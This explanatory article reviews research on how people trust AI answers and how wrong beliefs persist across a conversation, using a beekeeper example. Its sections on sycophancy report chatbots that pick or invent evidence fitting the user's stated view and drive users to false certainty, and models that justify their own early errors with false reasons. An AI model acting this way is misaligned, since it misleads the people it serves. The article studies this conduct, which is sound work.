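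The expressions of doubt seem to have worked partly by making people more careful in general. People in the first-person group were about as accurate when an answer expressed no doubt (74%) as when it did (76%). They searched the web more often after answers that expressed doubt, 34% of the time compared with 23%. An assistant that admits uncertainty in its first reply might therefore affect how carefully a user reads later replies, though Kim and colleagues did not test a series of connected questions.

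How often people rely on an AI's answer depends heavily on how it words its confidence. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time, although few speakers would think that phrase much weaker than "I'm fairly sure it's". Developers can't assume that users will read such phrases as the probabilities the developers intended.

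*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell whether an AI model's answer is right. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all since replaced, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. When participants read the models' normal explanations, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers reached 75% to 78% on the same measure.

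Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

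Other features of a reply may help more than its tone. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in a controlled experiment that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers.

### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

An early error affects a user's trust very differently depending on whether the user notices it. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues documented *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake and to prefer a human instead. Baines, Dalal and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers in *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) and concluded that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. The distrust can also spread to other AI systems. In four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are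 Suspect* (2026), people generalised from an AI system's error more than from a comparable human error.

How much people use an AI tool seems to depend more on the number of errors they see than on the difficulty of the tasks where the errors occur. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports that people used an AI tool less after seeing more errors. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to use.

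Distrusting an AI system after an error can lead to worse decisions if the system is usually right. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a prediction task in which people learned the right answer after each attempt. When the AI had misled them, they trusted it less and made larger errors on the next attempt. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding needs confirmation. If the beekeeper knew that the neighbouring fields had not been sprayed, she would recognise the assistant's first reply as wrong and might then ignore good advice about mites.

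People follow AI advice in some settings. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning matches at the 2024 Olympics. Before most estimates, participants saw a figure labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, which the researchers had set somewhat too high or too low. The high and low figures were about 15 percentage points apart, and the estimates people gave after seeing them differed by 4.75 points, roughly a third as much. The label made no significant difference to this effect, though people were slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing an AI figure. Even the estimates of people who said neither source had helped them moved by 2.7 points. No participant saw the AI make a mistake, so the results show how people treat AI advice before they have a reason to distrust it.

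A mistake that goes unnoticed can raise trust instead. Suppose another beekeeper also lost his colonies to mites but is 80% sure that pesticide killed them. He thinks his assistant is equally likely to be a good one, which answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right half the time. He asks whether pesticide was the cause. He would expect a good assistant to answer yes with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the assistant wrongly answers yes, the probability he gives to its being a good one rises from 50% to

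0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%.

A correct "no" would have lowered it to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34%. Because he can check the answer only against his own belief, he would trust the assistant more after a wrong answer than after a correct one, even though his reasoning is sound.

Vicente and Matute's second experiment fits this pattern. People who repeated more of the AI's errors also rated it as more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), and these errors became more common as the AI phase went on. But this may be because people who trusted the AI more from the start copied it more, and the correlation disappeared in the third experiment. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used the AI noticed that it made errors, as did 81% of participants in the third, but many still followed it.

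### Early and late errors in a series

People who see a system do well at first may keep trusting it when it later makes mistakes. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, summarised in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made significantly more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they relied more on themselves, but they underestimated the system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) raises a similar concern that exercises meant to teach users where a system fails can leave them relying on it too little.

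In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of biased impression formation in lonely individuals*, Bellucci and Park (2023) tested whether the order of good and bad advice affects trust when two advisers give the same amount of each, although their advisers were human. In a card game, 35 people received advice from two advisers, one mostly honest at first and the other mostly dishonest. The advisers then swapped behaviour, and in the last part they were equally honest. Participants learned after each round whether the adviser had told the truth. Overall, they took more advice from the adviser who had started honestly (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations), although both had been honest equally often. After the swap, participants trusted the improved adviser more, but did not significantly reduce their trust in the one who had become dishonest.

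The evidence on visible machine failures is less consistent. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a summary of research led by Antino Kim, reports that early AI errors reduce trust more than later ones, even if the system is accurate afterwards. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, found no such difference. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a gap that chance could easily produce in a study of that size. Drivers are very likely to notice when the automation fails, but chatbot users may mistake a first error for a good answer and develop the trust that Nourani and colleagues saw after a strong start.

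### Advice in a real conversation

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) is one of the few experiments in which people could reply to the advice they received. It had 600 participants, a quarter of whom acted as human advisers. The others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser, and some with nobody. Those who discussed it began by stating a preference, which they were free to change. People preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but neither kind of advice changed how they divided the money.

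This could mean that people tend to keep a view they formed before talking to an AI, but the experiment did not include a group that talked to the AI before forming a preference. Participants were also deciding how generous to be, which people can settle by asking themselves what they want. The beekeeper is asking about a fact she does not know, so she has more reason to let the assistant's answer change her mind.

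## How a wrong belief shapes the next questions and the answers to them

Once the beekeeper believes that pesticide killed her bees, she asks about pesticide. The replies are then about pesticide too, so the evidence she sees depends on what she already believes. If the replies make her more confident, she is even less likely to ask about mites next.

### Testing a rule with examples that fit it

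Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To find it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but most students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. A student with that idea might try 6, 8, 10, hear that it followed the rule, and become more confident.

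Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average, and more of these conflicted with their ideas than fitted them (an average ratio of 1.79). The 22 had tried fewer than four on average, most of which fitted their ideas (a ratio of 0.24). Eighteen of the 22 announced a wrong rule that included the reason they had given for their first set. After Wason told students that a rule was wrong, more than half of the sets they tried next still fitted it.

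### When looking for fitting examples makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that Wason's students were using a positive test strategy, trying sets that should follow the rule if their idea was right, and that they were not necessarily trying to prove themselves right. Whether such a test can show that a hypothesis is wrong depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table shows this for someone who thinks the rule is "increasing by two".

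| True rule | How the hypothesis relates to it | Sets that can show the hypothesis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only sets that break the hypothesis, such as 2, 4, 7 |
| Three even numbers | Partly overlaps | Sets that fit it, such as 1, 3, 5, and sets that break it, such as 4, 6, 2 |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only sets that fit it, such as 1, 3, 5 |

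Wason deliberately chose a rule for which positive tests could not reveal the mistake. Outside the laboratory, people usually do not know which row of the table they are in. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are often the better choice when someone is trying to explain something uncommon. Let p be the share of all cases in which the event happens, and suppose that the hypothesis predicts it in an equal share of cases. The number of false alarms then equals the number of misses, so

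(share of positive predictions that are wrong) / (share of negative predictions that are wrong) = (1 − p) / p.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 colonies in a district die, including 40 of the 100 colonies near sprayed fields. Someone who thinks that colonies die if and only if they are near sprayed fields has a 60% chance of finding a survivor if they check a colony near the fields. If they check a colony elsewhere, they have about a 7% chance (60 in 900) of finding that it died. Checking a colony where they expect deaths is therefore nine times as likely to reveal the mistake.

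This argument assumes that the test can come out either way. The beekeeper's questions about pesticides don't meet this condition, because no correct answer would count against pesticide as the cause. She could instead send dead bees to a laboratory, which might find no pesticide residue. That would also be a positive test, because she would be looking for something she expects to find if she is right.

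People may also test an idea differently when it isn't their own. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports that students consistently tried to disprove hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used another strategy when they also had to generate them. The beekeeper got her explanation from the assistant, so she might examine it more critically than one of her own. However, the idea was not entirely new to her, because she already gave pesticide a 30% chance before she asked.

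### Search terms that lean towards a belief

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how people's beliefs affect what they search for and what they learn from searching. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote a search term for each. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned to one side. The direction of the terms correlated only weakly with people's beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was 0.34 among 713 people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of these people said they had chosen their search term to confirm their beliefs.

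In six studies with 1,658 people, Leung and Urminsky measured the effect of search results by randomly assigning participants to search Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In a follow-up, people got different search terms but all saw the same results, and their beliefs did not differ. The search terms therefore seem to have affected beliefs by changing which results people saw.

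In another study, 774 people each read a ChatGPT reply to one of these narrow queries. The replies came from GPT-3.5, which has since been replaced. People who read replies to opposing queries differed by 0.50 to 0.53 standard deviations in their beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, although the replies also acknowledged the other side. One-sided searches can also affect decisions. Among Dutch students assigned to search for the benefits of caffeine, 52% took home a caffeinated drink rather than a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

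Unlike these studies, a study of 751 people estimated how much of a belief's persistence comes from people's own choice of search terms. Half the participants used their own terms to look up the health effects of caffeine, and the rest all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people using their own terms, those who differed by one point in belief before the search differed by 0.64 points afterwards, compared with 0.55 points among people using the shared term. The direction of people's own terms accounted for 0.045 points, or about 7%, of the 0.64. Narrow terms therefore helped to preserve people's beliefs, but they explain only a small part of why so much of the original difference remained after one search.

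A longer session would give this small effect more chances to accumulate, or people more chances to correct it. In a study of 130 people, half did a second search on caffeine. Their final beliefs correlated with their initial ones at least as strongly as those of people who had searched once (0.73 versus 0.58, a difference that was not statistically significant). A reminder had more effect than a second search. Before an assigned search, some people had to consider how the opposite search term might have affected their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

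### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

People may ask more one-sided questions in a conversation than in a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested this with 115 people, who researched a political question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and then wrote a short essay. Each person used either a search engine or one of two GPT-4 chatbots, one with source links and one without. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents, and the researchers instructed the chatbots to stay neutral.

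The researchers subtracted the percentage of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the plain chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave sources. One possible reason is that people write longer and more opinionated messages to a chatbot.

But the more one-sided questions did not clearly lead to more one-sided beliefs. Attitudes changed by close to zero in all three groups, and the essays favoured people's initial views to the same degree in each. When people then read two new articles, however, chatbot users agreed more strongly with the one on their own side than with the opposing one, by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users.

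In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the slant of a chatbot's replies affects what people ask next. They gave some people a chatbot that favoured their existing view and others one that opposed it, and compared both groups with the users of the neutral chatbots in the first experiment.

| Chatbot's position | Queries for the user's view minus queries against it | Essay sentences for the user's view minus sentences against it |
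|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 42.9 points | 51.7 points |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 34.8 points |
| Opposed the user | 12.3 points | 15.6 points |

People typed their first query before reading any reply, so the large difference in queries presumably arose later in the session. This is fairly direct evidence that an answer can shape the next question. A chatbot that disagreed with people hardly affected what they asked, although it seems to have affected what they wrote. People whose chatbot agreed with them moved 0.27 points further towards their existing view on a six-point scale, compared with 0.00 for the neutral group, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). The neutral group had also taken part earlier, so comparisons with it were not fully randomised.

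The wording of a question can also change what an assistant says about the same facts. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) measured how often pairs of answers agreed on whether a medical treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. When models got the same positively worded question twice, their answers agreed 75.4% of the time in single-turn tests and 78.4% in multi-turn tests. When one question was worded positively and the other negatively, agreement fell to 72.4% and 70.7%. Wording therefore explained only a minority of the disagreement, but it had a larger effect in multi-turn tests. *FramingQA* (2026), which tested nine open models on law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that a model can be highly accurate on each version of a question and still answer the versions inconsistently.

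### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to favour what the user already believes or wants to hear. An assistant can do this by giving way when a user objects, or by choosing true examples that favour the user's view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove that choosing examples this way can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what they think they know.

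In their analysis, a user gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h). She tells the assistant one hypothesis, h*, which she chooses with probability p(h*). An unbiased assistant ignores what she said and draws its next example, d, from the real world. If she updates on many such examples by Bayes' rule, she will come to favour the hypothesis that best predicts what really happens.

A sycophantic assistant instead draws an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true, so it gives example d with probability p(d | h*). She does not know this and updates as if the example came from the real world:

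new p(h) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′), where the sum runs over all hypotheses h′.

Her average new belief is this value times the probability that she gets example d, summed over all possible examples. The probability that she gets d is Σ p(d | h*) p(h*), where the sum runs over all the hypotheses she might have named. This is the same sum as the one in the denominator, so the two cancel. That leaves p(d | h) p(h), which adds up to p(h) over all possible examples, so on average her belief is the same after the reply as before.

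Suppose that many beekeepers are undecided between pesticide and mites, and that the cause was mites. An observation points to the true cause 60% of the time and to the other one 40% of the time. A single observation that points to pesticide raises a beekeeper's belief in pesticide from 50% to 60%, and one that points to mites lowers it to 40%. Half of the beekeepers name pesticide to a sycophantic assistant, which then gives them a pesticide observation 60% of the time. Their average belief in pesticide becomes

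0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%.

The other half name mites, and their average becomes 48%. The overall average is still 50%. An unbiased assistant would have given everyone a pesticide observation only 40% of the time, which would have lowered the overall average to 48%, slightly closer to the truth.

Individual users grow surer even though the average belief across users stays the same. Someone who keeps naming the same hypothesis keeps getting examples typical of it and approaches certainty. If users instead choose a hypothesis each round in proportion to their current beliefs, each user's confidence in a given hypothesis still drifts towards 0% or 100%. Because the average cannot change, 79% of people who start out 79% sure of pesticide would end up certain of it, regardless of what actually killed their bees.

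The result for the average depends on users naming hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If they always name the hypothesis they find most likely, those who start out favouring the wrong answer move further from the truth on average. In the proof, users' only mistake is to think that the assistant chose its examples without regard to what they said. Rabin and Schrag's model, by contrast, assumes that people misread evidence.

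### A number puzzle run by a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this prediction with 557 people and a version of Wason's task, run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, said what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The first set was always 2, 4, 6. The chatbot chose the other sets, so participants could not test sets of their own as Wason's students had.

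| How the chatbot chose the sets | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis while following the true rule | 14.1% |
| No instructions about the sets, but told to agree enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| To fit both the participant's hypothesis and the true rule | 8.4% |
| No special instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% |

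Most people in every group failed to find the rule, but those who saw random sets found it five times as often as those with the default chatbot. This difference was highly significant, although the comparison was exploratory. Between the first and third rounds, confidence in their answers fell by an average of 56.8 points among people who saw random sets. It fell by 20.6 points with the chatbot that chose contradicting sets, but rose by 5.4 with the default chatbot and by 9.5 with the one that chose fitting sets.

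Several planned comparisons of discovery rates gave weaker evidence. The rate was 8.4% with fitting sets and 14.1% with contradicting sets, but this difference was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did worse than the one that chose contradicting sets, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), and its 95% confidence interval just included zero.

Neither discovery (p = 0.686) nor confidence (p = 0.159) differed significantly between the default chatbot and the one that chose fitting sets. Batista and Griffiths call the two chatbots statistically equivalent, but their test for discovery counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and neither group's discovery rate was that high. A default chatbot might also produce similar results without considering the participant's hypothesis, if it offers typical sets of even numbers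 such as 8, 10, 12.

The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the people who saw random sets and 1.8% of those who saw fitting sets, a significant difference in dropout. The proportion who gave a final hypothesis did not differ significantly (p = 0.060). Batista and Griffiths had planned to exclude everyone with incomplete data but instead recovered partial answers where they could. Dropout is unlikely to explain the main result. Even if the discovery figures also left out 16.1% of the random group, and none of those people would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%.

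Sets chosen to contradict a participant's current idea may have helped less than random sets because they ruled out fewer ideas. If a participant thinks the numbers go up by two, the chatbot might show 2, 8, 14. That set disproves the idea but still fits "evenly spaced numbers" and "increasing numbers". A random set such as 40, 6, 18 rules out all three. The beekeeper might similarly learn more from a broad list of what kills colonies in winter than from a reply with only arguments against pesticide as the cause.

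When an assistant does the investigating, it may test ideas much as Wason's students did. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (*Failing to Falsify*, 2026) gave eleven model setups similar puzzles with up to 45 turns each, and the models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and setups that tried more sets that conflicted with their guess tended to do better. Prompts adapted from research on people, such as an instruction to try a set with an opposite property, raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six setups that reasoned at length before answering. The other five averaged 19% with or without the prompts. Most of these models are now old, so the success rates probably understate what current assistants can do.

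### A simulated conversation with a sycophantic assistant

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish ideas, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a computer model to examine whether sycophancy alone could produce such certainty. Their simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true. Each round has four steps:

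1. The user states one of the claims, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The assistant privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true claim and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The assistant reports one fact. An impartial assistant picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one gives whatever report will most increase the user's belief in the claim she just stated, and invents it if necessary.
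4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the assistant is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues varied the probability that each reply is sycophantic from 0 to 1. At each level, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many had a *catastrophic delusional spiral*, their term for the user becoming at least 99% sure of the false claim. The user starts at 50%, and each misleading report multiplies her odds on the false claim by 1.5. To reach 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, she needs 12 more misleading reports than correct ones, because 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130.

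With an impartial assistant, simulated users almost never became sure of a false claim. The rate rose with sycophancy, and was significantly higher than with the impartial assistant even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the false claim, because the replies no longer depended on the truth. An assistant that made up random reports also misled users, but less often, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

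#### An assistant that reports only true facts

Chandra and colleagues then limited the assistant to true facts but let it choose which one to mention. When the user states the false claim, an always-sycophantic assistant can support it unless both facts point to the truth, so it can do this 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial assistant's report supports the false claim 40% of the time. When the user states the true claim, the corresponding figures are 84% (1 − 0.4²) and 60%.

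An always-sycophantic assistant of this kind therefore moves a user towards the truth faster when she states the true claim than it moves her away when she states the false one. She gets on average 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 more correct reports than misleading ones each time she states the true claim, and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 more misleading reports than correct ones each time she states the false claim. The two effects balance if she states the false claim about 71% of the time (0.68 / 0.96). If her belief in the false claim is below that level, reports tend to move her towards the truth, but a chance early run of misleading reports can carry her above it, where they tend to move her away. The beekeeper, at 79%, would already be above it. If only half of the replies were sycophantic, the balance point would be about 92%, so on average the replies would still move the beekeeper towards the truth.

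In the simulations, limiting the assistant to true facts made spirals rarer but did not prevent them. Making even one reply in ten sycophantic still increased their rate significantly.

#### A user who knows the assistant may be sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies but not how often its replies are sycophantic. She estimates this rate while judging the claim. Spirals were much rarer than for the naive user. When the assistant could invent reports and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant. At 60% and above they became rarer, because the user could quickly recognise the sycophancy and discount the replies.

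A user who knew about sycophancy spiraled more often with a sycophantic assistant limited to true facts than with one that could invent facts. True facts were harder for her to discount, presumably because selecting facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing them. Telling users about sycophancy and preventing false statements each reduced spirals, but even with both measures, spirals remained more common than with an impartial assistant.

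These results show that even a user who reasons perfectly can be misled, but they do not measure how often real users are. The simulated user treats every report as new evidence and updates on it, for up to 100 rounds. To go from 79% to 99%, the beekeeper would need eight or nine more misleading reports than correct ones, but she has only four replies left.

Real chats that led to delusions also contain much that the model leaves out. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 36.3% of the chatbots' messages reflected back what the user had said, and 37.5% ascribed grand significance to the user. A perfect reasoner would ignore restatements and compliments because they are not evidence. Some real spirals may therefore depend on people taking agreement and praise as signs that they are right, which the model does not include.

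### Whether accurate answers to narrow questions are enough

Chandra and colleagues' factual assistant and Batista and Griffiths' chatbot that chose fitting sets can both mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing evidence that suits a view the user has expressed. An assistant that simply answers the user's question can mislead her without choosing evidence this way, because her question may already have narrowed the evidence.

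Suppose the beekeeper asks, "What signs are there that pesticide killed my bees?" The assistant looks at two facts about her case, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the true cause. If either fact points to pesticide, the assistant mentions one that does, because that is what she asked for. Otherwise, it says that the evidence points elsewhere. If pesticide was not the cause, the assistant will still find a fact that supports pesticide 64% of the time, just as the factual sycophant does.

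The effect on her belief depends on whether she takes into account that she asked only for support. If she treats the supporting fact as a random one, her belief rises from 79% to 85%. But an assistant looking for support would find a supporting fact 84% of the time if pesticide was the cause and 64% of the time if it was not, so her belief should rise only to about 84%. If the assistant replies that nothing points to pesticide, her belief should fall to 63%, but it would fall only to 72% if she treated the reply as one random contrary fact. When pesticide was not the cause, her average belief after the reply is about 76% if she allows for how she asked and just over 80% if she does not. The loop can therefore arise without sycophancy, but only if she forgets that she asked for one side.

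The difference between the two ways of reading the reply grows when the assistant has more facts to choose from. If it can search ten such facts, it will find at least one sign of pesticide more than 99% of the time, even if pesticide was not the cause. The beekeeper therefore learns almost nothing when it finds one, but if she read the reply carelessly, she would still raise her estimate to 85%.

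Leung and Urminsky's results, including those with ChatGPT's replies, suggest that people do not fully account for how they searched. However, these were single searches, mostly with assigned terms. Sharma and colleagues' first experiment, which is closer to a whole session with a neutral assistant, found more one-sided questions but no significant difference in attitudes or essays. Participants entered only three or four queries each, on political questions they already had opinions on, and the chatbots drew on balanced sources. The experiment therefore does not settle whether narrow but accurate answers would strengthen a mistaken factual belief over a longer session.

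The beekeeper's actual questions were narrow in another way. She took pesticide for granted and asked how long residues stay in beeswax, rather than asking for signs of pesticide poisoning. Her wrong belief can survive such a session, even if she grows no more confident in it, because nothing in the session tests it. If she stays 79% confident and acts on that belief, her new colonies are in as much danger as if she had become certain.

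An assistant could keep a user's questions from reinforcing a wrong belief by answering more broadly than the user asked. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some got the most relevant answer to their question, and others got a balanced answer of similar length. Those who got the balanced answer had more positive beliefs about ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40) and rated it about as useful and relevant as the other group rated theirs. The study did not measure which group's beliefs were more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can expose people to more misinformation when false claims about a topic are common.

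The assistant could also question the user's assumptions. *XYBench* (2026) tests whether models respond helpfully to questions based on misconceptions. But a model has to identify which assumptions are wrong, and *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) finds that checking assumptions poorly makes answers to ordinary questions worse. The beekeeper's assistant may be especially bad at this, because her mistaken assumption came from its own first reply.

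## How the assistant carries its own early error forward

Before each reply, a language model normally rereads the whole conversation, including its own replies. When the beekeeper asks how far spray drifts, the model therefore reads her first question, the reply that blamed pesticide, and the new question. That reply sounded certain, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess.

This did no damage in her session, because the correct answers about drift and beeswax are the same whatever killed her bees. It could do damage if she asked a sixth question, about how to keep the new colonies alive. A model given only that question would probably mention mites, but one also given its own diagnosis might write only about spray.

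Zhang and colleagues described an early form of this problem in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). Models that began with a wrong answer went on to give false reasons for it. They could often recognise those reasons as false when the researchers asked about them separately, so the later errors did not come simply from a lack of knowledge.

### Instructions revealed one piece at a time

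Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse models do when a user explains a task gradually. They split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which they call shards. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages, one at a time.

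The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, of which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the strongest. They ran each instruction ten times in each of the first three conditions below, and tried the last two on a smaller scale as remedies.

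| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list |
| Sharded | One piece per turn |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then a final message that repeats them all |
| Snowball (unrelated to Zhang's term) | One new piece per turn, along with all the earlier ones |

Every model did worse on every task in the sharded condition than in the full one. The paper's introduction reports an average fall of 25 points, from 90% to 65%. Its results section gives an average relative loss of 39%, which is more than those figures imply. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the published scores average about 84% for full instructions and 49% for sharded ones. In the concatenated condition, models scored 95% as high as in the full condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

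The scoring favoured the longer conversations. A model could attempt an answer at every turn, and the conversation ended in success at the first correct one, whereas a model given the full instruction had one try. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into even two pieces made results much less reliable.

### Less able or less reliable

To find out whether models lost ability or became erratic, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten runs of each instruction, scored from 0 to 100:

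aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of its attempts at ten problems. If it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each problem in six out of ten runs, both are 100.

Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112% between the full and sharded conditions. The best and worst runs of the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly became less reliable rather than less able. But their measure of aptitude is generous. On a task marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are normally enough for a score of 100, so a model can keep a high aptitude score while failing most of the time. For someone who has only one conversation with an assistant,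 the average score matters more than aptitude.

Reducing the randomness with which a model picks its words hardly helped in sharded conversations. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 on full instructions but stayed at around 30 in sharded conversations. Laban and Hayashi suggest that a difference of one word fragment in an early reply can lead to larger and larger differences later.

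### Four explanations from the logs

Laban and Hayashi looked for causes in the records of these conversations and proposed four.

An assistant can make an early error by answering too soon. On code and maths problems, models that made their first attempt in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its guesses may conflict with what the user says later.

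Models also seemed to build on their old attempts instead of starting over. Their answers got longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct programs were 27% longer.

The third explanation is that models neglect the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, and only 8% were to documents from the second or third.

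Finally, long replies may bring in assumptions that the model later confuses with the user's requirements. On the code task, conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. The paper's introduction instead lists wrong assumptions as a separate explanation and leaves out the neglected middle turns.

These are correlations. Laban and Hayashi did not make some models wait and others answer at once, so a model may have answered early, or at length, on problems that would have gone badly anyway.

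### Repeating what the user has said

The two remedies, recap and snowball, repeat the user's information so the model does not have to collect it from several messages. Laban and Hayashi tried them on the four tasks with right or wrong answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| Concatenated | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Sharded | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |
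| Snowball | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The final recap recovered about half of what the models had lost (44% for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o). Repetition at every turn recovered 31% and 18%, respectively, although the paper reports a gain of 15% to 20%. Only repetition at every turn is practical, because an assistant cannot tell which of a user's messages will be the last.

The most informative comparison is between the recap and concatenated conditions. The last message of a recap conversation contains everything in the concatenated message, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with the recap, even though it had several earlier chances to answer. The difference was the conversation before the recap, which included GPT-4o's own earlier attempts. The comparison does not show whether those attempts lowered the score or whether any long stretch of text would have had the same effect.

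### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

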